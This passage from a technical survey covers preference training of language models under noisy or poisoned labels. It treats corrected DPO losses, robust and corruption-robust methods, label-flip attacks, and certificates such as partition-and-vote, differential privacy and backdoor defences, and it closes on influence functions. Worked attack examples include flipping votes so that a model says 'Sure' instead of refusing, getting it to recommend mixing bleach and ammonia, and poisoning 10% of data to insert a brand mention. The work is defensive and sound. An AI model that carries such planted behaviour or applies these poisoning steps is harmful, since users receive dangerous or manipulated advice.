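With ε = 0.1 and one label, the best margin is 2.20, so training has a finite target. But on average, smoothing has the same effect as a second round of random label flips at rate ε. It lowers the observed share from 0.82 to 0.756 and the reward gap from 1.52 to 1.13, a bias that more data does not remove.

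A third option is to leave the labels alone and include the flips in the model's prediction. The loss is then

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

The expected value of this loss differs from the clean loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, but its minimum is in the right place. With enough labels for a pair, the predicted share matches q when σ(m) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is also what the unbiased correction gives. The loss cannot fall below −log(1 − ε), or about 0.105 at a flip rate of 10%.

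The next table shows how strongly one label pulls on its margin under each loss, for ε = 0.1. A negative margin means the model disagrees with the label.

| Margin | Ordinary DPO | Unbiased correction | Label smoothing | Flips included in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.002 |

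Only the last loss greatly reduces a label's influence on training when the model confidently predicts a different one. This helps if the label is wrong, but it slows the model's correction if the label is right. The loss is also not convex in the margin, so training can settle at a poor solution.

### Training as if the labels were clean

If labels are flipped at random with a probability below one half, most labels should still favour the same one of two responses. A developer who cares only about that ranking may therefore not need a corrected loss. The 2024 paper *Label Noise: Ignorance is Bliss* proves a general version of this point for classification. Training that ignores the noise comes close to the lowest error that any method can guarantee, even when the noise varies between examples, provided the noisy labels still carry enough information about the correct class.

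Early stopping helps for a related reason, since every label has the same weight in the gradient at the start of DPO. If only the last layer is trained, flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies the expected first gradient by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Training on the noisy labels therefore starts towards the same ranking rule as it would on clean labels, but more slowly.

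Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, turn this into a guarantee for DPO and related losses after a limited amount of training. They consider two kinds of prompt, each with a different preferred response of one token. The model's features for each kind of prompt cluster around a mean direction on a sphere. With N comparisons and a concentration a, which is larger for tighter clusters, the guarantee allows flip rates up to

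1/2 − C · ((2 + a)/a) · √(log N / N).

Below that rate, the share of new comparisons that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most a constant times

exp(−d · a² / (5(2 + a))),

where d is now the number of features. For 512 features and a = 1, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵. For a = 1/8 it is 0.47, hardly better than the 0.5 that guessing would achieve.

The formal conditions are far stricter than "well separated" suggests. If 2φ is the angle between the two mean directions, the theorem requires cos φ < a/(5(a + 2)). The right-hand side is always below 0.2, so 2φ must exceed about 157 degrees. The theorem also requires tan φ ≤ √(log N), where N is the number of comparisons. At such angles, N must exceed e²⁴, or about 26 billion. This second condition may be an artefact of the proof, but the theorem as stated covers no existing preference dataset.

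Im and Li also measured features in Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. If their figures for separation and feature length use the same units, the two mean directions were about 8 degrees apart for one behaviour and 2 degrees for another. Their experiments, in which the better-separated behaviour tolerated more flips, therefore support the general trend rather than the theorem.

They suggest that the theorem also holds when the flip probability differs between examples, with ε as the average rate. This is safe to assume only if the flips are unrelated to the features. If annotators mislabel mostly long answers, the first gradient changes direction as well as length. Luo and colleagues also note that flips in a minority of comparisons can mislead ordinary DPO if they depend on the features.

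Ranking accuracy is also a much weaker goal than keeping the output change small, because flipped labels shrink the reward gap even when the better response still ranks higher. Training that ignores the noise can be nearly optimal for choosing the better response and still give the wrong probabilities.

### Planning for the worst nearby dataset

Distributionally robust training does not assume that flips are random. It minimizes the highest average loss on any dataset within a chosen distance ρ of the observed data. If the clean data lie within that distance, their average loss cannot exceed this maximum.

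How much the data can differ within a radius ρ depends on the distance used. In total variation, a radius of 0.1 allows for any dataset that differs in 10% of its examples. In W1, the same radius allows for 10% of labels to be flipped if each flip counts as a distance of 1, but only 2.5% if it counts as 4.

Protection against label noise weakens the preferences that training learns. Suppose 82% of the observed labels for one pair favour A and ρ = 0.1 in total variation. The clean share could then be anything from 0.72 to 0.92. The logistic loss is hardest to reduce when preferences are closest to even, so robust training behaves as if the share were 0.72 and learns a reward gap of 0.94 instead of 1.52. If the observed share is between 0.4 and 0.6, it learns no preference.

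The table compares the resulting loss on clean data with the loss from ordinary training, for two possible clean shares.

| Clean share favouring A | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

If random flips caused the noise, the clean share is 0.90 and robust training makes the result worse. Robust training helps only in the second case, where the errors had strengthened the majority, and the gain is small. With no noise, robust training on a 90% preference produces a gap of 1.39 rather than 2.20.

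Distributionally robust training gives more weight to examples with a high loss, so it often gives more weight to mislabelled ones. It guards against an unfavourable dataset without identifying which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues place Dr. DPO, a method from 2024, in this family. Dr. DPO guarantees a limit on a worst-case loss but does not separately estimate each label's reliability.

### When an adversary alters a share of the data

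Corruption-robust methods assume that someone who has seen the data may alter a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the responses themselves. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, first trim the data, looking for the rewards that best explain a share 1 − ε of the comparisons. The algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons that best fit the current rewards and refitting the rewards to those comparisons.

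When the data don't cover every direction of the feature space, a single set of rewards is not reliable enough, so Mandal and colleagues keep every set that explains the data almost as well as the best one. They then choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable of these sets. This pessimism stops training from optimising the policy for high rewards that only a few altered comparisons support.

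Their guarantees limit how much true reward the policy loses relative to a target policy, and the limit depends on how well the data cover the features. The strongest condition, uniform coverage, requires the compared responses to differ in every direction. A weaker one, a low relative condition number, requires the data's variation to be at least a fixed fraction of the variation in the target policy's responses. Adding a limit on the "generalized coverage ratio", which concerns the target policy's average features, gives an intermediate result. The table shows only how the limit depends on ε.

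| Coverage | Dependence on ε | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Low condition number and bounded coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Low condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Under the weakest condition, cutting the corruption to a hundredth of its size reduces the limit by only about two thirds.

The missing factors matter even more for language models. One of them grows with the square or cube of the number of steps. If each token counts as one step, a 500-token response has 500 steps, and the cube is 125 million. Treating the whole response as a single step avoids this, but the reward must still be linear in known features. Preference probabilities must also not be close to 0 or 1, for the same reason as in the bounds on flipped labels. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in a simulated grid world and leave language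 models to future work.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider a narrower threat, in which an attacker can only flip labels, and at most K of them. Flipping a label adds the margin m to the loss. In a log-linear policy, m is a linear function of the parameters, so each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount throughout training, equal in size to β times the distance between the features of the two responses. A developer can therefore calculate before training how far each flip could shift the gradient, and Yang and colleagues remove the K pairs with the largest shifts.

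Removing clean pairs can also shift the gradient. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 pairs, of which 100 could each shift the summed gradient by 1 if flipped, and the rest by 0.1. Without trimming, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by 0.01. Trimming the 100 most sensitive pairs reduces the shift an attacker can cause to about 0.001, but losing those pairs could add a shift of up to 0.011, according to the formula for that effect.

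Yang and colleagues' general formula for the total shift always exceeds the simple limit for ordinary DPO, because it contains that limit plus two other terms. Trimming helps when the removed pairs have roughly the same average gradient as the rest, which the developer can't confirm without clean labels. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the bound ranks defences.

Their result also limits how much the model's outputs change, which most results for corrected losses do not. The divergence between the two policies is at most half the squared distance between their parameters, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance over whole responses is at most half the parameter distance. But the parameter distance depends on curvature. Suppose β = 0.1, the trained features have 100 dimensions, the feature difference for every pair has length 1, and K is 1% of the data. The long-run bound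 on total variation is then at least 60, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. If training stops when the step sizes add up to 100, the bound is about 0.15, so here too the useful guarantee comes from stopping early.

### Limits that no method can beat

When labels are flipped at random at a known rate, more data eventually removes the error, but when an adversary controls a fixed share of the data, some error remains at any dataset size.

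Suppose 100 of the 100,000 comparisons in a dataset are between responses A and B. In one case, 55 of the clean labels favour A, and in another, 45 do. An attacker who can alter five labels, or 0.005% of the dataset, can make the count 50 to 50 in either case. The two datasets are then identical, so any method that picks one response will be wrong in one of the two cases.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for training from numerical rewards. When an adversary can alter a share ε of the data, every method loses reward of order

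d · H · ε

in some environment, where d is the number of features and H the number of steps. The simplest case has a separate feature for each combination of situation and action. With d combinations, at least one of them receives no more than 1/d of the data. If the adversary spends the whole budget there, the noise rate on that combination is at least dε. This is the same concentration that let 100 replaced examples take over a rare prompt.

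Once d reaches 1/ε, no useful guarantee is possible across all environments. With ε = 0.1%, this happens at 1,000 features. Collecting the data more cleverly does not help, because Zhang and colleagues' lower bound holds even when the developer chooses beforehand how to distribute the data. The bound describes the hardest environments, so a real task with more structure may be easier. For instance, the effective number of features is smaller if clean examples of one prompt also inform the answers to others.

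Not knowing ε creates a separate problem. Suppose 60 of 100 labels favour A. If an attacker could have altered at most five, the clean majority must favour A, but if the attacker could have altered 15, it may favour B. The labels are the same in both cases, so deciding how cautious training should be requires outside information about the attacker. Zhang and colleagues prove that without good coverage, no method can adapt automatically to an unknown ε. Assuming a high ε is cautious, but it makes training discard or give less weight to more of the clean data.

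### Estimating the reliability of each comparison

Real labeling errors are concentrated on hard prompts and unreliable annotators, but a single flip rate assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong. Learned weights can instead vary between examples. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) allows both the flip rate and the direction of the flips to differ between pairs.

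For one pair with a clean share p and an observed share q, they show that weighted DPO recovers the clean reward gap when

log(weight of A labels / weight of B labels) = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.82, labels for A need about twice the weight of labels for B. This formula works for any pattern of flips, but it requires p, which is what the developer wants to learn. The theorem avoids this problem by defining the weights as those that minimize the loss under clean preferences. It shows that the right weights exist and that a developer with a perfect clean reference could find them.

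In practice, Qu and colleagues replace the clean reference with a consistency test. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then choose weights that keep the model's preference the same. Their theorem does not cover this step. The test could miss consistent errors, such as a preference for longer answers.

Luo and colleagues ask instead how much a single label can reveal about whether it was flipped. They consider the case when the clean preference probabilities are known and a label is equally likely to be clean or flipped. If the clean preference probability is p, where p is at least one half, even the best possible test is wrong with probability 1 − p. This error rate is 10% for a 90% preference but rises to 40% for a 60% preference, which is not much better than guessing.

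Even at lower flip rates, honest minority opinions look the same as mistakes. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped. If 90% of clean labels favour A, half of the labels for B are flips. If 99% of clean labels favour A, about 92% of the labels for B are flips, but if only 60% do, about 14% are. In close comparisons, a filter that removes every surprising label would therefore delete mostly honest opinions.

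Luo and colleagues show that every flipped label in a dataset of n comparisons can be identified if all reward gaps exceed log n by a small factor, but not if the gaps are bounded on a fixed share of the data. At a gap of log n, the higher-reward response is preferred with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99.9995% for 200,000 comparisons. More labels for each comparison would help, as would knowing who gave them.

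Their own method gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The label counts fully at w = 1, has no effect at w = 1/2 and is reversed at w = 0. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction contradicts the label strongly enough. Training alternates between updating the reliability weights and updating the policy.

When a fixed share of labels is flipped, this procedure provably finds the right direction for a linear reward and identifies nearly all the flips as the dataset grows. This is stronger than an earlier guarantee for R3M, which requires the share of flips to shrink toward zero. But the new guarantee also requires reward gaps to grow faster than log n as the number of comparisons n increases, so almost every preference becomes nearly unanimous. The first fit must also point in roughly the right direction, which consistent errors can prevent.

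The theorem covers a fixed number of rounds, and its error bound more than triples with each round. The proof does not cover the settings that Luo and colleagues used for a language model. In those settings, they expect at best a bias about as large as the flip rate.

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased correction | Independent flips at a known rate | The clean loss on average | An overestimated rate or one label per pair |
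| Label smoothing | A chosen smoothing rate | A finite reward gap, even for one label | The need for accurate probabilities, since its bias remains |
| Short, uncorrected training | Independent flips and widely separated features | Correct ranking of most new pairs | Overlapping features or flips that depend on them |
| Distributionally robust training | Clean data within a chosen distance | An upper limit on the clean loss | A radius that is too small, or so large that it hides real preferences |
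| Corruption-robust RLHF | At most a known share altered, linear rewards and good coverage | A limit on lost reward | Rare prompts or an underestimated share |
| Trimming sensitive pairs | At most K flips and a log-linear policy | A limit on parameter and output change | Low curvature or the loss of informative pairs |
| Weights from clean preferences | A perfect clean reference for every pair | The clean reward gap | A missing or biased reference |
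| Reliability weights | Nearly unanimous preferences and a good first fit | Recovery of most flips | Close preferences or consistent errors |

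## Certificates that no small change to the data can alter an output

A certificate is a proof, computed for a given model and prompt, that no change to k or fewer training examples could have altered the output. This covers both random mistakes and poison designed by an attacker who knows every detail of the training. The guarantees described so far require assumptions about the loss, the features or the pattern of errors, whereas a certificate requires only that at most k examples contain errors.

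A certificate also applies to bad examples already in the data. If there are k of them, the clean dataset is k changes away, so a certificate for k changes proves that training on clean data would have led to the same output, even if nobody knows which examples are bad. The output can still be wrong, because a model trained on clean data can also make mistakes.

### Partition and vote

In 2020, Levine and Feizi introduced a simple way to certify classifiers. The developer splits the data into S disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes the majority vote as the output. Each example belongs to one part, so changing it affects at most one model. In the worst case, that model's vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the leading answer is ahead by 2k + 1 votes, changing up to k examples therefore cannot alter the output.

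Suppose 20 models give 14 votes to answer A, 4 to B and 2 to C. Four changes leave A at least 2 votes ahead, but five can produce a tie at 9, so the certificate is for k = 4. If all 20 models agree, nine changes leave a majority of at least 11 to 9 and ten can produce a tie, so k = 9 is the largest certificate that 20 parts allow.

Which part an example goes into must not depend on the rest of the dataset. If a developer sorted the examples alphabetically and cut the list into 20 blocks, adding one example near the top could push a different example across each boundary and change all 20 parts. Assigning each example by a fixed function of its own text avoids this. Replacing an example can then affect two parts, the one that loses the old text and the one that receives the new text, so it counts as two changes.

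The number of examples in each part limits the noise rate that a vote can certify. A vote over S parts can certify fewer than S/2 changes, so with m examples per part, the certified share of the data is below 1/(2m). With 100 examples per part, the share is below 0.5%. Certifying 5% noise would require parts of fewer than ten examples, and a model learns little from so few. The method is therefore better suited to protecting against a few planted examples than against the error rates of ordinary preference data.

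The vote does not protect against consistent errors spread throughout the data. If all 20 models learn the same bias towards longer answers, a certificate for k = 9 shows only that changing nine labels would not remove it.

### From single labels to text

In a classifier, the vote settles the whole output, but in a language model, changing one token changes the context for every token after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore have the models vote one token at a time. All S models receive the same text so far and vote for the next token, and the winning token is added to the text before the next vote. If k changes to the data cannot alter the first token, the models whose training data was not changed receive the same text at the second position as they would have without the changes. The same reasoning applies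 at each later position, as long as none of the earlier tokens can be altered.

Suppose the winning votes for the first four tokens of a response would stay the same under up to 8, 6, 3 and 9 changes to the data, respectively. With five changes, only the first two tokens are certified. The third could change, and the models would then vote on the fourth after different text, so the fourth token's margin no longer guarantees the result.

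Under this guarantee, which Ghitu and Wicker call stability, any change to the output counts as a failure. That suits a chemical recipe, where 2.2 grams instead of 2.3 could matter, but it is too strict for much other text. In their example, a response about cleaning a kitchen surface opens with "You" and recommends bleach and water. A poisoned model might instead open with "To" and recommend bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. The change in the first word is harmless, so they define a second property, validity, which requires only that the attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output.

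Targeted Partition Aggregation, the algorithm for validity, finds the fewest votes an attacker must change to make a chosen token win. The attacker takes votes from the leading token until it and the second are level, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on, giving every vote to the target. Taking votes from any other token would not lower the total that the target has to beat. The table shows the steps of an attack on a refusal, with "Sure" as the target.

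| Changes | Sorry | I | No | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

It takes five changes for "Sure" to tie with the leader, so validity holds for at least four changes. Stability fails after one change, because moving a single vote from "Sorry" to "I" produces a tie.

The formula printed in the paper differs from this procedure because it counts the votes the target ends with instead of the votes it gains. For a split of 15 votes to 5, the formula gives 10, although six changes are enough to put the target ahead by 11 to 9. The problem disappears when the target starts with no votes, which is probably common for an unusual harmful token.

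An attacker has to win the vote at every token to produce a whole harmful phrase, so the phrase requires at least as many changes to the data as the token that needs the most. Ghitu and Wicker instead use the token that needs the fewest, which is a stricter test. Either way, the certificate covers one exact wording, so a proof that no attacker can induce "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

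Voting on every token is slow because all the models must finish one vote before the next can begin. Instead, each model can write m tokens on its own before the models vote on the complete phrases. This divides the number of validity votes by m but splits the vote between different wordings. If each model independently picks the favoured token 95% of the time, it writes the favoured phrase 77% of the time for 5 tokens and only 36% for 20. In tests with five-token phrases, Ghitu and Wicker found certificates similar to those from token votes. Later phrases were more robust than earlier ones, partly because the models began giving stock refusals.

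### Attacks that must succeed more than once

An attacker may need the poisoned model to stand by its dangerous advice when a user asks "Are you sure?" The same spoiled parts then have to change the result of several votes, which can be harder because the best parts to spoil for one prompt may not matter for another. Ghitu and Wicker use integer programming to find the largest share of prompts whose outputs any one set of k parts could alter.

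The reported results for validity look too good. With 20 parts and k = 9, the share of prompts with a certificate for the first token rises from 26% to 95.5% for Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, but a counting argument puts the maximum below that. In the vote least favourable to an attacker that nine changes can still overturn, the leader has 17 votes and the target has none. The target then finishes strictly ahead only if all nine spoiled parts had voted for the leader, which is true of 14% of the possible sets of nine. An average set therefore alters the output for at least 14% of the 74% of prompts that lack individual certificates, or about 11% of all prompts. The attacker's best set alters at least as many, so at most about 89% of prompts can be safe.

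A reversed condition in the printed program may explain the discrepancy. It lets the attacker use only the parts that already vote for the target, which are exactly the parts the accompanying proof excludes. The individual certificates do not depend on this program.

### Results for tool calls and preference training

The largest experiment concerns agents that call external tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each part. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. They counted every valid call other than the one the model itself made as a harmful target.

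| | Untuned model | LoRA in all layers | LoRA in last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Median certified radius | – | 249 | 163 |
| Radius as a share of the data | – | 0.5% | 0.33% |
| Seconds per answer on one GPU | 0.3 | 150 | about 25 |

The highest possible radius is 250, so at least half of the prompts had a nearly unanimous vote. If the printed formula produced these results, the figure of 249 would still be nearly right, but the lower figure could be well above the true value. Running all 500 models in parallel would bring the time back to about 0.3 seconds but would need far more hardware.

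The paper doesn't compare the 67% accuracy with that of a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so readers can't tell how much partitioning the data lowers accuracy. Training that does very little can also easily produce a high radius. Five hundred copies of the untuned model would always agree and would have a perfect certificate, because the data had no effect on them.

For preference training, Ghitu and Wicker divided HH-RLHF into 20 parts and trained three small models on each part with DPO. The table gives the stability results for the plain vote.

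| Model | First token certified, k = 1 | First token certified, k = 9 | Certified length in tokens, k = 1 | Certified length in tokens, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.14 | 0.50 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.75 | 0.25 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.30 | 0.45 |

A run-off, in which the models vote again between the two leading tokens, raises the first-token figures to 100% at k = 1 and to between 42% and 62% at k = 9, but the certified length remains about 8 tokens at k = 1 and about 1 token at k = 9. The individual certificates of validity against a specified harmful response are longer, covering 20 to 25 tokens at k = 1 and 8 to 9 at k = 9.

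HH-RLHF contains at least 49,388 pairs, the number that GPT-4o-mini judged in the study of safety labels described earlier. If the 20 parts cover the whole dataset, nine changes (k = 9) affect less than 0.02% of the pairs. A random label error rate of 0.1% would affect more than five times as many.

Ghitu and Wicker's experiments do not establish their conclusion that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO, because they tested the two methods under different conditions. The supervised models had 500 parts and the DPO models had 20, which alone limits the DPO certificates to nine changes. The supervised task was to choose one of 150 tools, while the DPO models wrote open-ended replies. The starting models and the amount of training also differed.

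Most of the gap disappears when each median is compared with its own maximum possible value, which removes the effect of the number of parts. For OLMo-1B trained with DPO, 54.8% of first tokens remain valid at k = 9, so the median prompt is also at the maximum. For the other two models, the median is 7 or 8 out of 9. A fair test would use the same starting model and partition for two runs, one trained on the preferred responses alone and the other on the full pairs.

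The vote may also help when errors exceed the certified number. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make the model mention a chosen company, person or topic when asked "What do you think?" With OLMo-1B as the model and Tesla as the target, the attack raised the rate of mentions by 48.9 percentage points in a single model and by 5.7 points in the vote of 20 models. No certificate applies here, since every part of the data almost certainly contained poison. The single model also trained for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 for only 250, so part of the difference may come from shorter training.

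### Differential privacy as a limit on output change

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether any one person's data were in its training set. To achieve this, training has to be random, and changing one example may alter the probabilities of its possible results only slightly. Let A(D) be the result of training on dataset D, and let D′ differ from D in one example. For every set B of possible results, the definition requires

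P(A(D) ∈ B) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P(A(D′) ∈ B) + δ.

Privacy papers write ε for the privacy parameter ε_DP, which is unrelated to the noise rate. The term δ is a small allowance for failures, often 0.00001.

Changing k examples is k single changes in a row, so the factor grows to e^(k·ε_DP). With ε_DP = 0.1 and ten changed examples, the factor is e, or about 2.7. A behaviour with a probability of 1% under clean data can then rise to at most 2.7% (plus about 0.02 percentage points for δ = 0.00001).

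This is a direct bound on output change. Ignoring δ, the total variation distance between the results of the two training procedures is at most

tanh(k · ε_DP / 2),

which is 0.05 for one change and 0.46 for ten. Uniform stability limits only the average change in a loss, whereas this bound applies to anything the model does, including whole responses of any length. Nothing computed from the model afterwards can weaken it.

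The bound's probabilities are averages over training runs, so a behaviour with a 1% probability could be one that the models from 1% of runs show every time. A developer usually deploys the model from a single run. The bound also depends on the number of changed examples rather than their share of the data. If 0.1% of 200,000 preference pairs are wrong, k = 200, and with ε_DP = 0.1 the factor is e^20, or about 485 million.

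Developers usually make training private by clipping each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adding Gaussian noise. The noise is scaled to the clipping length, so it hides the contribution of any one example. In a large model, it can also hide most of what the model would otherwise learn from the data. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, point out that the total variance of the noise grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They record how the weights move during a short private run, find the main directions of that movement, and add noise only along those directions in the rest of training. With 1,000 directions instead of a billion parameters, the noise would typically be 1,000 times shorter.

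Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, measured how privacy affects DPO on Llama-8B. The responses' average score from a separate reward model was 1.49 at ε_DP = 1, 1.70 at 2 and 1.88 at 3, against 1.87 without privacy. These figures need caution because the paper's text and tables disagree in places, and because the score at ε_DP = 1 was lower than the 1.60 at ε_DP = 0, where training can learn nothing from the data.

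Even if the scores are accurate, they give little assurance about poisoned data. At ε_DP = 3, where the private model catches up, the bound allows one changed example to raise the probability of a behaviour from 1% to 20%. With two, it allows an increase by a factor of about 400, so it no longer excludes anything. The earlier calculation used a value of 0.1, which is a tenth of the smallest positive value that Chen and colleagues tried.

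### From privacy to certificates against backdoors

A backdoor attack changes the training data so that a trigger in the prompt later sets off behaviour the attacker chose. A vote certificate for a prompt does not cover the same prompt with the trigger added. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives certificates that cover small changes to the training data and the input together.

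An example with two classes shows how privacy leads to a certificate. Suppose 90% of private training runs classify an input as A and 10% as B. With ε_DP = 0.1, k changes to the data can raise B's share to at most 10% × e^(0.1k). This is 49.5% at k = 16, so A remains the majority answer for up to 16 changes.

The method also covers the trigger by adding random noise to the input and combining the privacy guarantees of the two sources of randomness. Using a single pair of values for ε_DP and δ would give too loose a bound, so the method tracks the smallest δ for every ε_DP. It also treats additions and removals separately, which gives tighter results but requires R + 1 calculations for R changes.

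The same framework covers partition and vote. If a developer picks one of N parts at random, R changes have at most an R/N chance of touching it. With 100 parts and ten changes, the chance is at most 10%. Noise on the input then adds its own δ for the remaining 90%:

δ_total = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_input.

The experiments used ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The private version requires training many models to estimate how often each answer occurs. Applying it to text would also require suitable input noise, because Gaussian noise makes sense for small changes to pixels, but a trigger phrase is not a small change to a prompt in that sense.

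### Bounds on every reachable parameter

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies a single model without changing how it learns, except for gradient clipping when an attacker can insert arbitrary examples. For each parameter, the method keeps an interval that contains every value the parameter could have reached under any allowed change to the data. The interval starts as a single point and widens with each training step, because some examples in the current batch may be poisoned and because earlier poisoning makes the current parameters uncertain, which makes even the gradients of clean examples uncertain.

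If no single example's gradient can exceed 1 and two of the 100 examples in a batch may have changed, those two can shift the average gradient by up to 0.04 in either direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the interval widens by at least 0.008 in that step if those extremes are possible. Uncertainty from earlier steps adds to this, much as the distance between two runs can grow from step to step when the loss is not convex.

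After training, a prediction has a certificate if the lowest possible logit for its class is higher than the highest possible logit for every other class. The intervals are wider than the range any real attack could produce, because they assume the worst case for each parameter separately. Sosnin and colleagues note that the bounds weaken roughly exponentially with network depth, and that useful results often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Training typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

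The method has worked best when most of the network stays frozen. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned only the dense layer of a small classifier to recognise a rare abnormality in retinal scans, with 6,000 images per batch. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch (10%) were wrong. That rate is far higher than any certified by having language models vote, but it applies to label errors in a two-class problem. The largest network they tested, PilotNet, predicts steering angles from camera images. They again fine-tuned only the dense layers, the widest of which has 100 units.

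In every setting of a shared test on handwritten digits with flipped labels, partition and vote gave certificates at least as strong as those it was compared with, but it needed 3,000 models to do so.

### Random flips as protection against flipped labels

Randomised smoothing protects against label changes by training many models on randomly altered labels. For each model, the developer flips each training label with probability q. The output is the most common answer across the models. The method relies on this vote, whereas label smoothing changes the loss for one model.

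The certificate follows from how little an attacker can change the random datasets. Flipping one original label changes the probability of any particular noisy dataset by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q, for q below one half. After k flips, the probability of any outcome of training has changed by at most

((1 − q)/q)^k.

Randomly flipping each label with probability q gives differential privacy for labels, with ε_DP = log((1 − q)/q). Suppose q = 0.4 and 10% of the models trained on the flipped labels give the less common of two answers. Changing three of the original labels can raise that share to at most 34%, but changing four could raise it to 51%, so the certificate is for k = 3. Raising q to 0.45 would extend it to k = 8 if the models still agreed as strongly. They probably would not, because random flips at that rate reduce a 90% preference in the labels to 54%.

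According to Sosnin and colleagues, the version for flipped labels applies only to linear models. On handwritten digits, its bounds were weaker than those of Sosnin and colleagues when few labels were flipped and stronger when more were flipped.

The main obstacle to certifying larger models is the need to train repeatedly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, used smoothing to certify classifiers against small changes to training images, adding noise to the images instead of the labels. They trained 10,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, which took 15 seconds each and 1.7 days in total on one GPU. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot. If one fine-tuning run of a language model takes an hour, 10,000 runs would take more than 400 days on one GPU.

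### Choosing between the methods

The methods certify different things, so their values of k are not directly comparable.

| Method | What it limits | Main cost | Largest models in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | Changes to the majority output for one prompt | Many models running for every answer | 500 copies of a 1B model, or 20 of a 4B model |
| Differential privacy | Growth in the probability of any behaviour across training runs | Noise that weakens learning | 8B for private training, ResNet18 for certificates |
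| Reachable parameters | Everything that one trained model could do | Loose bounds, especially for deep networks | The dense layers of PilotNet |
| Random label flips | Changes to the majority answer after label flips | Many training runs on much noisier labels | Linear models |

The bound from differential privacy does not weaken as a language model's replies get longer, but it gives useful protection only when the privacy parameters are very small. Partition and vote has the strongest results at the scale of a language model, for short outputs and small numbers of bad examples. It is easiest to justify for a few critical tokens, such as the amount and the recipient in a bank transfer. A developer could certify those details and ask a person to check any that fail.

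## Estimating how much a trained model depends on its data

Theorems and certificates cover worst-case data. A developer with one fine-tuned model often has a narrower question, such as how much its answers depend on 500 doubtful labels. Retraining without them would answer this directly, but testing each of 200,000 preference pairs separately would take 200,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of those runs from the existing model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

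### The influence function

Let F be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize it. Removing example z changes the loss to F(θ) − ℓ(θ; z)/n, up to a constant factor that doesn't move the minimum. The gradient is zero at the new minimum θ₋, so

∇F(θ₋) = (1/n) · ∇ℓ(θ₋; z).

One example among many should move the minimum only slightly, so θ̂ can stand in for θ₋ on the right. On the left, ∇F is zero at θ̂ and changes nearby at a rate given by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of F. This makes ∇F(θ₋) approximately H(θ₋ − θ̂), and solving for the change in the parameters gives

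θ₋ − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂; z).

Multiplying this change by the gradient of the loss on a test example estimates the effect on that loss. If the result is positive, removing z makes the model worse on the test example. To estimate the effect of replacing z, the developer uses the old example's gradient minus the new one's. For several examples, the developer adds the individual estimates together.

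The influence function uses the example's actual gradient and the curvature measured at the trained parameters, instead of the worst-case constants γ and G in the strong-convexity bound. The resulting estimate is usually much smaller than the bound, but it is only an approximation.

### A reward gap with one parameter

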